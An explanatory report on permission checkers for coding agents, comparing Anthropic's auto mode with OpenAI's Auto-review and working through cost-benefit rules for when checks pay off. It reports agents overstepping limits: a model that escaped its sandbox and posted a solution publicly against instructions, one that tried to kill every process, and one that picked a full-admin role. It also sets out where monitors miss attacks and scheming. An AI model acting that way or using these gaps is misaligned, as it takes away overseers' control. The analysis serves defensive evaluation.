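Anthropic tested its decision to show the checker only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the checker also received the agent's explanations and the tool outputs, it did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. When the checker saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

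The checker has to decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to the request. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. Auto mode blocks a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user consents. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

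Users can also set rules that apply before the checker runs, such as one that requires asking a person before every push. Telling the agent "don't push until I review" works too, because the checker reads the message. But in a long session the software condenses old parts of the conversation and may drop the message, so Anthropic recommends setting a rule instead for any limit that has to last.

Auto mode also checks work that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user request, so any action that follows it would look authorised. The checker therefore compares the instruction with the user's real request at the handover, while that request is still available, and reviews the second agent's actions once that agent finishes.

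After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the software ends the process if there is no one to ask.

Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. The checker launched with more than 20 blocking rules, and the documentation now lists over 40 kinds of blocked action. Anthropic has also loosened some rules. For example, the checker used to limit which branches the agent could push to, but it now allows ordinary pushes to nearly any branch of the project.

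### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for each stage when it launched the checker.

| Test set | Error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms about 20-fold but more than doubles the number of missed bad actions. If one action in 1,000 is bad, it prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and lets about one more bad action through. Anthropic's choice of settings implies that it considers this tradeoff worthwhile.

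The measured miss rate on real actions is 17%, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample of 10,000 calls, but all of them were from Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from that of customers.

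In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. More rules about dangerous commands would do little to prevent such errors. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

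### Auto mode compared with people

Anthropic argues that the right comparison is with what users do at the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands. The published totals give these counts:

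| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' misses, since most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

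The study probably understates how well people would catch dangerous commands on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, which should favor a checker with written rules about such commands. Whether a real overeager action is dangerous often depends on what the user meant, and the user may be better placed than the checker to judge that.

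Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake does more harm. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the type of work rather than how actions were checked.

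Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its account of three companies that use auto mode, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, plus two more by outside firms. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, and the checker's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples it had studied.

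The other firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the checker helps, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it. The true success rate could also be as high as 5% if the ten runs of each scenario tend to have the same outcome, since there were only 72 scenarios.

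The test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

The software developer Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Rehberger reported attacks that succeeded against auto mode in three or four of five runs. He warned that such small samples don't establish a general success rate, but they do show that some kinds of attack can succeed.

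*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of how auto mode handles overeager actions. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that the researchers classed as dangerous (95% range: 73.8% to 87.4%).

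The tier system was part of the problem because it never sends edits inside the project to the checker, and those edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. The checker judged the other 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Together these figures imply that about 36% of the dangerous actions skipped the check, so a perfect checker in the same position would have caught only about 64%.

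Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they made every request ambiguous on purpose, and requests in ordinary work are not all ambiguous. Since their test in the spring, Anthropic has moved to a newer model and given the checker more information, such as whether a repository is public. But users do leave things out of their requests, and a catch rate measured on ordinary work is least reliable for those requests.

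### The sandbox boundary in Codex

Codex needs approval only for actions that go beyond its operating limits. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network, so it must request approval to download a software package, for example. Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to Auto-review, a second agent that approves or refuses them.

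Strict limits prevent harm but also keep agents from finishing some of their work. When Zhu and colleagues cut coding agents off from the network, the success rate of attacks fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks completed fell by 24.5 percentage points. A reviewer that approves network requests one at a time might recover much of the lost work, though they didn't test that.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

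According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the agent's tool calls and their outputs. It can also look things up itself, as long as it changes nothing. The tool outputs let it check whether the agent looked up a branch name or invented it, which Anthropic's checker can't do. But it is also exposed to the agent's explanations and to anything an attacker has planted in a file. Anthropic found that this extra material made its own checker worse, and OpenAI hasn't published the same comparison.

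On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When the injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Auto-review would probably catch a smaller share of real overeager actions. Anthropic's checker missed 5.7% of synthetic cases but 17% of real ones, although the synthetic cases covered only data leaks.

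Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved themselves. It may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, because people approve requests so readily.

OpenAI also limits repeated refusals, ending the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A rolling limit like this suits long runs better than Anthropic's fixed total of 20 blocks. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, but it would almost never have ten false alarms in 50 reviews.

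Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. In OpenAI's attack tests, it sometimes approved commands it should have refused. It also isn't meant to protect against a scheming model, meaning one that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. They recommend other methods for this risk, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

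### Tokens and delay in practice

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many tokens or seconds its checks add. In August, Anthropic said only that the checker uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call. OpenAI tracks the added delay, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report it.

Some users find the overhead large. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reported that Auto-review accounted for far more turns than the models the team had chosen, in a month with 12,092 turns in total. Another user suggested turning it off or loosening the policies that trigger it. The complaint is compatible with the 7.2% review rate in OpenAI's snapshot. If the dashboard counts one turn for each user request, and the agent takes 50 actions to complete it, that rate produces between three and four reviews per turn. A review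 may also be much shorter than the agent's own turn, so the number of turns is a poor measure of token use.

A company can measure the overhead itself. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's machine by default. Claude Code can log each request it sends to the checker, but not the reviews that Anthropic's servers run as part of the agent's own model calls. If a company has too many reviews, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs or a narrow rule that allows one test command. Broad rules such as "allow python" also reduce the number of reviews, but they remove the boundary the reviews protect.

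The checks also save people time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the checker is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from false alarms.

### What each rule leaves unchecked

Anthropic decides whether to skip a check mainly by the type of action, and OpenAI by how far its effects can reach. For example, an agent tidying a project folder might run a command to delete old experimental results that version control doesn't track. Because the folder is inside the sandbox, OpenAI's Codex runs the command without review and the results are lost. Anthropic's auto mode sends the command to its checker, whose rules require it to block the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session.

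Auto mode's rule fails when an edit has effects outside the project. Suppose a project file lists the servers that a company runs, and another program shuts down any server missing from the list. If the agent removes a line, neither product checks the edit, because it is an ordinary change to a project file. Ji and colleagues saw agents do something similar in clean-up tasks when the expected command-line tool was unavailable. The agents edited files that recorded the system's state, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks.

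Anthropic has partly closed this gap by checking edits at a later step. The agent can change a deployment setting freely, but when it commits or pushes the change, the checker examines whether the change would leak secrets or make private material public. One check covers a whole group of edits and still runs before they leave the user's machine. It doesn't help if another program reads the edited file directly.

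A sandbox has a clear advantage when a command does something its text doesn't reveal. Suppose a user asks the agent to run a project's tests, and a colleague's old test script resets a shared database. A checker that reads only the request and the command has little reason to object. In Codex, the script can't reach the database without network access, so the agent has to request that access, and the reviewer gets a chance to find out why the script needs it.

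A builder can use both methods, since Claude Code also has a sandbox. Even together, they test mainly for damage, not correctness. Neither product would check the module that charges an online shop's customers twice, because an agent can write all of it with ordinary edits inside the project.

### When a later check is enough

It is reasonable to let edits run without a check if something else checks them before they matter. A later check can replace a blocking one if the action can be undone, nobody relies on the result in the meantime, and the later check reliably happens.

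@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese trade report from October 2026, describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team bases human review of code changes on risk. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and automatic reviewers examine every proposed change before it joins the main project. A classifier then rates the risk of each change. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need approval from one person, and high-risk changes need it from two. Employees use new features before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty one.

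Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. The reversal figures also leave out faulty changes that nobody noticed.

Publication is different because nobody can make readers forget what they have read. OpenAI gave its long-running model the public benchmark task of training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to the company's Slack. The model got around its sandbox and proposed its solution on the benchmark's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but several participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

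The model spent about an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox before it posted anything. A monitor of the whole run, like the one OpenAI later added, could have responded to the pattern of attempts, whereas a check on each action would have had to recognise the danger from a single attempt. When that monitor pauses a session, the user may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The monitor reviews actions after they run, but it can still prevent an outcome that takes many steps to reach.

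OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's false alarm rate or its overhead. It made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. In one low-severity case that the new safeguards missed in OpenAI's replays, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to kill every process on the machine that it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it took effect. If it had worked, it would have killed the processes in a single step, before a monitor that reviews completed actions could pause the session.

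## Working out whether a check pays for itself

Anthropic and OpenAI both let an agent edit project files without a check, which makes economic sense if checking would cost more than the damage it prevented. A builder can test this for any type of action with a short calculation. The argument for following the result is that a dollar spent on checks that prevent ten cents of damage would do more good if spent on backups or a better checker for riskier actions. A rule to check everything wouldn't settle how much to spend, because a builder can always add another checker.

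### The break-even formula

A check changes the expected outcome of an action in three ways. If the action is bad, which happens with probability p, the checker stops it with probability r and saves the loss L. The check itself costs c every time. If the action is harmless, the checker wrongly stops it with probability f, and the false alarm costs F. Together:

Net value of a check = p·r·L − c − (1 − p)·f·F

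| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of actions that are bad | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| r | Catch rate | 89% | Anthropic's comparison with paid testers |
| L | Loss from a bad action | $5,000 | Assumed |
| c | Cost of one check | $0.002 | Assumed |
| f | False alarm rate | 0.4% | Anthropic's launch test |
| F | Cost of a false alarm | $0.50 | Assumed |

With these numbers, a check prevents $0.445 of damage on average and costs $0.002 to run plus another $0.002 in false alarms, a net gain of about $0.44 per action. Over 200 actions, the builder spends $0.80 and avoids $89 of expected damage.

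Setting the net value to zero gives the rate of bad actions at which the check breaks even:

p = (c + f·F) / (r·L + f·F)

Here the break-even rate is about one bad action in 1.1 million, so the check would still pay if the agent were 100 times as reliable as assumed. At the assumed rate of one bad action in 10,000, the check pays whenever a bad action would cost more than about $45. If undoing a bad edit costs $5, checking edits loses money, which supports the exemption for project files.

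The result doesn't depend much on the catch rate. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, auto mode caught only 19% of dangerous actions, and a check with that catch rate would still gain about $0.09. The result doesn't depend much on the price of tokens either. Late in a long run, a check might read 52,000 tokens. At an assumed $1 per million, c rises to about five cents and the gain falls to $0.39.

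Suppose instead that a person does the check, spending a minute worth $1 and catching 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Leaving out false alarms, the check prevents about $0.07 of damage per action, for a net loss of $0.93. It pays only if a bad action would cost more than about $73,500. At the original cost of a bad action, even a person who caught every one would prevent only $0.50 of damage for each $1 spent on checking.

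### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers have long used a simpler version of this calculation. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) considers a factory that has to decide whether to test purchased parts before assembly. Inspecting a part costs k1, and dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part costs k2. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below.

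It is best to inspect either every part or none, because each inspection costs k1 and saves p·k2 on average, whichever part is inspected. The rule is the net-value formula for a perfect inspector, with r = 1 and f = 0.

One television maker tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would have broken even if 1% of circuits were bad, but only about 1.5 in 10,000 were. The tests wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

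At a bank, by contrast, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. Clerks made at least one in 1,000, so Deming advised checking every transaction. But he also says that people who check such work find only half the errors, or two-thirds at best. If they find half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, and checking saves nothing if the clerks' error rate is also one in 1,000.

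The rule applies only if the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, a bad part always makes that test fail, a good part never does, and replacement parts are available. The defect rate must also be predictable, which Deming calls statistical control. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) stresses that even under "no inspection" the factory keeps sampling to check that the rate hasn't changed. Likewise, a builder who exempts a type of action from checks should keep auditing a sample of those actions.

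Agents often don't meet the condition about a final test. Nobody can test an email after the agent has sent it, so L isn't a known repair cost. Deming writes that manufacturers face the same limit once a faulty product reaches a customer, because the repair is then a small part of the cost and the lost business can be enormous and impossible to estimate. A new model version or a new kind of attack can also change an agent's rate of bad actions without warning.

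When quality is unpredictable, Deming recommends Joyce Orsini's rules, which don't use the defect rate. The factory inspects everything if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, and nothing if k2 is less than 10 times k1. In between, it tests 200 parts from each lot and inspects the rest only if it finds a bad one. In the worked example, the loss is 2.5 million times the cost of a check, so a builder using these rules would also check every action, even without knowing p.

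*Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) also warns against treating the conditions behind such a calculation as fixed. In one case, the cheapest way to reach the required reliability was to give each inspector 60 items a day, but that would have taken more inspectors than the company could easily find. The company instead improved supervision and some of the physical conditions, and the best workload tripled. Deming wrote of the original calculations, "They did not tell us that we had to accept those circumstances." A builder can change L in the same way. If backups cut the loss from $5,000 to $50, the check gains only about a twentieth of a cent per action.

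### When a finding is worth reporting

A check can also produce a finding that isn't worth anyone's time to read. Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's code reviewer to choose comments that maximise:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is what the author saves by learning of a real bug. The formula leaves out the reviewer's computation because the reviewer has already done it by the time it has something to report. From then on, a report mostly takes up the reader's attention.

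Suppose verifying a reviewer's comment takes $5 of a programmer's time and a wrong comment does another $5 of harm, partly by making people trust the reviewer less. A bug that would cost $200 is then worth reporting if it has more than about a 5% chance of being real. A typo that is worth $1 to fix isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

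When the reviewer commented on changes written entirely by Codex, the author changed the code in response to 46% of the comments. If 46% of the comments were also correct, catching a real bug has to be worth about $17 on average for the comments to pay for themselves. The true share could be higher or lower, because authors ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice. False alarms do less harm during training, where no programmer has to read the comments, so OpenAI accepts a much more sensitive reviewer there.

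### How long a checker should think

A checker that can reason at length also has to stop at some point. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treat thinking as something an agent should buy only when it is worth the price. They define the value of a computation, which in words is:

Value = expected result of the best choice after thinking − expected result of the best choice now − cost of thinking

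*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this to language models and gives the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation has a positive value. Thinking has no value if it can't change the choice, a point that Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, takes from Russell and Wefald's book. A checker whose verdict the software ignores therefore uses resources without any benefit.

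Suppose a checker takes a quick look at an action and estimates a 1% chance that it is bad. With the losses above, running the action would cost $50 on average and blocking it about 50 cents, so the checker should block it for now. Thinking further could save at most those 50 cents, by showing that the action is harmless, so it is worth doing if it costs two cents. If the checker instead estimates the chance at one in 10 million, running the action costs a twentieth of a cent on average, so two cents of further thought would cost more than it could save.

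*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same balance to verification for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and counts the delay as part of the cost. It also points out that a checker may have to act on the interface to gather evidence, and that these actions can have effects of their own.

### The cost of deciding whether to check

Working out the value of a check takes computation, as does working out whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on with no natural end. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), the exact value of a computation is in general intractable. A common shortcut is to value each computation as though the agent would act immediately after it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that when the underlying reasoner is good, perfect reasoning about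 what to compute will probably do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution after more computation, though some such reasoning can still be better than either.

In the worked example, adding a small model to decide which actions to check saves money only if it rarely exempts bad ones. If the model costs $0.001 per action and exempts half of all actions, it saves $0.002 per action in checks and false alarms, for a net saving of $0.001. But exempting even 1% of the bad actions that the checker would have caught adds more than $0.004 per action in expected damage. The model is worth using only if it exempts fewer than about one in 445 of those bad actions.

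In the 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the agent's program as a whole instead of the deliberation behind each decision. For a builder, this means deciding in advance which types of action to check. Spending $1,000 of an engineer's time on that adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each of the next 10 million actions. Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's sandbox boundary are both decisions of this kind.

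### Adding another checker

An extra checker is worth only what it catches among the bad actions that the existing one misses. If s is that share, and the new checker has cost c₂ and false alarm rate f₂, then for rare bad actions:

Net value of the extra check ≈ p·(1 − r)·s·L − c₂ − f₂·F

In the worked example, the existing checker misses one bad action per 91,000 actions. An extra checker that costs the same to run and raises as many false alarms would break even if it caught about 7% of these missed actions. If it caught 89% of them, the same rate as the existing checker, it would gain about $0.045 per action, a tenth of what the existing checker gains.

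Using a checker's overall catch rate in place of s overstates the checker's value. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If we used the overall rate, a $1 human check added after auto mode would appear to break even at a loss of about $670,000, but the break-even loss at the correct rate is about $1.8 million.

Auto mode's second stage catches nothing the first stage missed, so its only benefit is removing false alarms. In the worked example, cutting the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% saves about four cents per action, but the extra misses cost about five cents, so the second stage loses money. It would pay for itself if a false alarm cost more than about 64 cents rather than the assumed 50. A false alarm probably does cost more than that when false alarms are common, because at a rate of 8.5% an agent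 would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions. The sample behind the miss rates is also too small to show whether the second stage pays for itself.

### An interactive user and an overnight run

A checker's value depends partly on whether someone is waiting for the agent. If the user's time is worth $1 a minute and a check takes 1.57 seconds, as Safety Sentry's did, the wait adds about 2.6 cents to c. Nobody waits overnight, but a false alarm can stop the run until morning. If one false alarm in 50 does this, wasting $175 of work each time, F rises from $0.50 to $4.

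| Setting | c | F | Net value at L = $5,000 | Smallest loss worth a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting, run continues after a block | $0.002 | $0.50 | $0.44 | $45 |
| User waiting | $0.028 | $0.50 | $0.41 | $340 |
| Overnight, a block may end the run | $0.002 | $4.00 | $0.43 | $200 |

The setting hardly affects whether a check pays for itself when an action could do $5,000 of damage, but when the action could do $100 of damage, the check pays for itself only in the first row.

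Different improvements are also worth making in each setting. Suppose doubling the checker's computation would halve its false alarms. When the agent runs overnight, this would save 0.8 cents per action for an extra 0.2 cents. When a user is waiting, it would save only 0.1 cents for the same extra 0.2 cents, and the user might also wait longer. L may differ too, because someone watching the screen might notice a bad action and undo it, while an unattended agent can build on it for hours.

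### When the inputs are guesses

Most builders can measure c and f on their own work, but p and L are harder to measure. With $5,000 at stake, it is very hard to prove that skipping the check is right, because a builder would have to review about 3.3 million actions and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that the agent takes fewer than one bad action in 1.1 million. Proving that the check pays for itself takes much less evidence, since three bad actions in 100,000 would be enough.

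A rare, very expensive action can also account for most of the average loss. Suppose 999 bad actions in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $4.9 million. The average is still $5,000, but 98% of it comes from one action. After 100 incidents, a company has about a 90% chance of having seen only $100 losses. If so, it would set L at $100 and conclude that the check gains half a cent per action, about a ninetieth of the true figure.

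The catch rate has the same weakness. If the checker stops 89% of the $100 mistakes but would miss the $4.9 million one, the check really is worth only half a cent. So r should be the share of the expected loss that the checker prevents, not the share of bad actions it stops. A test set of ordinary mistakes can't measure the share of loss prevented. Averaging also assumes the company survives the rare loss, which is a reason not to decide on cost alone.

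A large enough guess at the loss can justify almost any spending on checks. A one-in-a-billion chance of a $1 billion loss supports spending up to a dollar on every action, and nobody can measure either number. A builder can at least repeat the calculation with p and L ten times higher and ten times lower. In the worked example, the check still barely pays when both are ten times lower. The human check loses money if only one number is ten times higher, but gains about $5.80 per action if both are.

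### The checker that approves nothing

High losses can also push a checker into refusing everything. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, studied this with four language models that review code. They used 720 proposed patches for 360 software issues, with one patch per issue that passed a set of tests and one that failed. If C_FA is the cost of accepting a bad patch and C_FR the cost of rejecting a good one, a reviewer minimises the expected cost by rejecting any patch whose chance of failure is at least:

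C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

If accepting a bad patch is as harmful as rejecting a good one, rejecting a patch is the better choice when the probability that it is bad exceeds 50%. This threshold falls to 9.1% when accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

In one design, the reviewer estimated only the risk and did not see the costs. Ordinary code then combined the reviewer's estimate with another model's score and applied the threshold. When the costs were equal, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, compared with 1 for rejecting every patch. When the cost ratio was 10 to 1, it accepted none.

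This is partly because the experiment was designed so that half the patches failed. Accepting a patch therefore required evidence ten times as likely to come from a good patch as from a bad one, and the second model's all-clear was only about 1.4 times as likely to come from a good one. If one patch in ten had failed and the all-clear had been equally informative, it would have lowered the risk that a patch was bad to about 7%, low enough to accept it. Kudum and colleagues warn that their comparison with rejecting every patch doesn't carry over directly to real projects, and they didn't test agents' individual actions.

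The reviewers did worse when they saw the costs and made the decision themselves. They didn't reject everything, and at 10 to 1 they lost between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue. Changing the costs and threshold in the prompt moved their risk estimates by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the patch and the evidence stayed the same. Three of the four gave lower estimates on average when wrong approvals cost more. For one of those three, DeepSeek, the change wasn't clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. Another, Mistral, often gave the threshold in the prompt as its estimate. A builder should therefore ask the checker only how likely an action is to be bad, and apply the costs in code.

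The worked example has the same problem in a more extreme form. A loss of $5,000 is 10,000 times the $0.50 cost of a false alarm, so Kudum and colleagues' formula would have the checker block any action with at least a 1 in 10,001 chance of being bad. The average action's chance is already higher than that. A checker with no information could therefore block every action and appear to break even, preventing 50 cents of damage per action at a cost of 50 cents in false alarms. But the 50-cent cost applies only to an occasional refusal that the agent can work around. If the checker blocks every action, the agent does no work, and each refusal costs whatever that work was worth.

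## When cost should not decide

The break-even formula fails when a bad action puts the operator out of business or when someone else bears the loss, because it assumes that the operator covers the loss and carries on.

### Losses with no recovery

Suppose a company has assets of $500,000, and each action its agent takes earns $1 but has a one in a million chance of bankrupting the company. A check that always prevented the bankruptcy would save 50 cents per action on average. If the check cost 60 cents, it would not be worth paying for according to the formula.

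Over a million actions, that advice is wrong even on average. Without the check, the company has a 63% chance of going bankrupt, and its earnings stop when it does. After subtracting the expected loss, its expected earnings are about $316,000. With the check, it keeps 40 cents per action, or $400,000 in total, and is still in business. The formula is wrong because it leaves out the future earnings the company loses when it goes bankrupt.

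Adding future earnings to L, the loss from a bad action, would fix this. Other irreversible losses are harder to price, because no payment reverses a death or makes leaked medical records private again. Averages also leave out how people feel about disasters. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

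This argument can justify unlimited spending on tiny risks. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs any price. The argument is then no use for deciding what to do, because blocking an action can also carry a tiny chance of ruin. For example, a checker that stops an agent from installing a security update may leave the company open to attack.

HSE deals with this by expecting employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, although an unlikely event such as an earthquake may qualify if the consequences are serious enough. A builder could similarly require a description of how an agent might cause the loss with the permissions it has. Writing that description may reveal a cheaper precaution than a check, such as denying the agent access to the company's main bank account so that no checker has to watch for attempts to empty it.

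### People outside the bargain

An operator who skips a check keeps the savings, but the damage may fall on others. They may be colleagues whose branches the agent deletes or customers whose records it publishes, and they didn't choose the checker's settings. In the worked example, a check costs about 0.4 cents, including false alarms, and prevents 44.5 cents of damage. An operator who bears less than about 1% of that damage saves money by skipping the check, even though skipping it loses 44 cents per action overall.

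Liability or insurance can make the operator bear the cost of this harm. If the operator has to compensate everyone the agent harms, L includes their losses and the formula works again. Even weak liability can justify a cheap check. In the worked example, the check would be worth paying for if victims recovered about 1% of their losses. If the check cost 20 cents in all, they would have to recover about 45%.

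Holding the operator liable works least well when the harm is hard to trace or very large. People can't claim compensation for a leak they never learn about, and a court can't collect more than the operator owns. Insurance helps with large losses, and an insurer can require checks as a condition of cover. But the insurer has to estimate how often agents cause serious damage, and like the builder, it has too little data. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it helps least with losses that money can't repair.

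### Gross disproportion in British law

British safety law takes cost into account but favours the precaution. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, the owner had an absolute duty to secure them and could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner had to show that the money, time and trouble needed to avert the risk were grossly disproportionate to it.

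HSE uses this test to judge whether employers have made risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between these extremes, an employer may have to adopt a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. The greater the risk, the more the cost can exceed that harm before HSE considers it grossly disproportionate, but HSE has no formula for how much more.

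The law covers health and safety, but a builder could apply the same standard to losses such as deleted files. Suppose the builder skips a check only when it costs more than ten times the damage it prevents. The builder would run the check in the $5,000 example, which already pays for itself. A check on an edit that costs $5 to undo costs about nine times the damage it prevents, so the builder would have to run that too. For such a small loss, though, a builder could reasonably set the limit at two or three times and leave those edits unchecked.

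The burden of proof matters more than the multiplier. To skip the check in the $5,000 example, a builder would have to show that the agent takes fewer than one bad action in 11 million. The builder would need to review about 33 million actions, ten times as many as under the ordinary formula, and find no bad ones.

The standard still doesn't require every possible check. At the catch rates in Anthropic's study, having a person approve every action that Anthropic's auto mode has already allowed would cost about 350 times the damage it prevented. HSE warns its own staff against demanding one barrier after another. But when a precaution would cost too much to apply everywhere, HSE expects employers to consider whether it is practicable in particular places. A builder who can't justify human review of every action might still have to provide it for changes to a live system.

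HSE also has rules about which costs count. Employers can include lost productivity, so an agent's builder could include work that a check wrongly blocks. HSE doesn't take the employer's ability to pay into account, so a small company couldn't use a lack of money to justify skipping a check.

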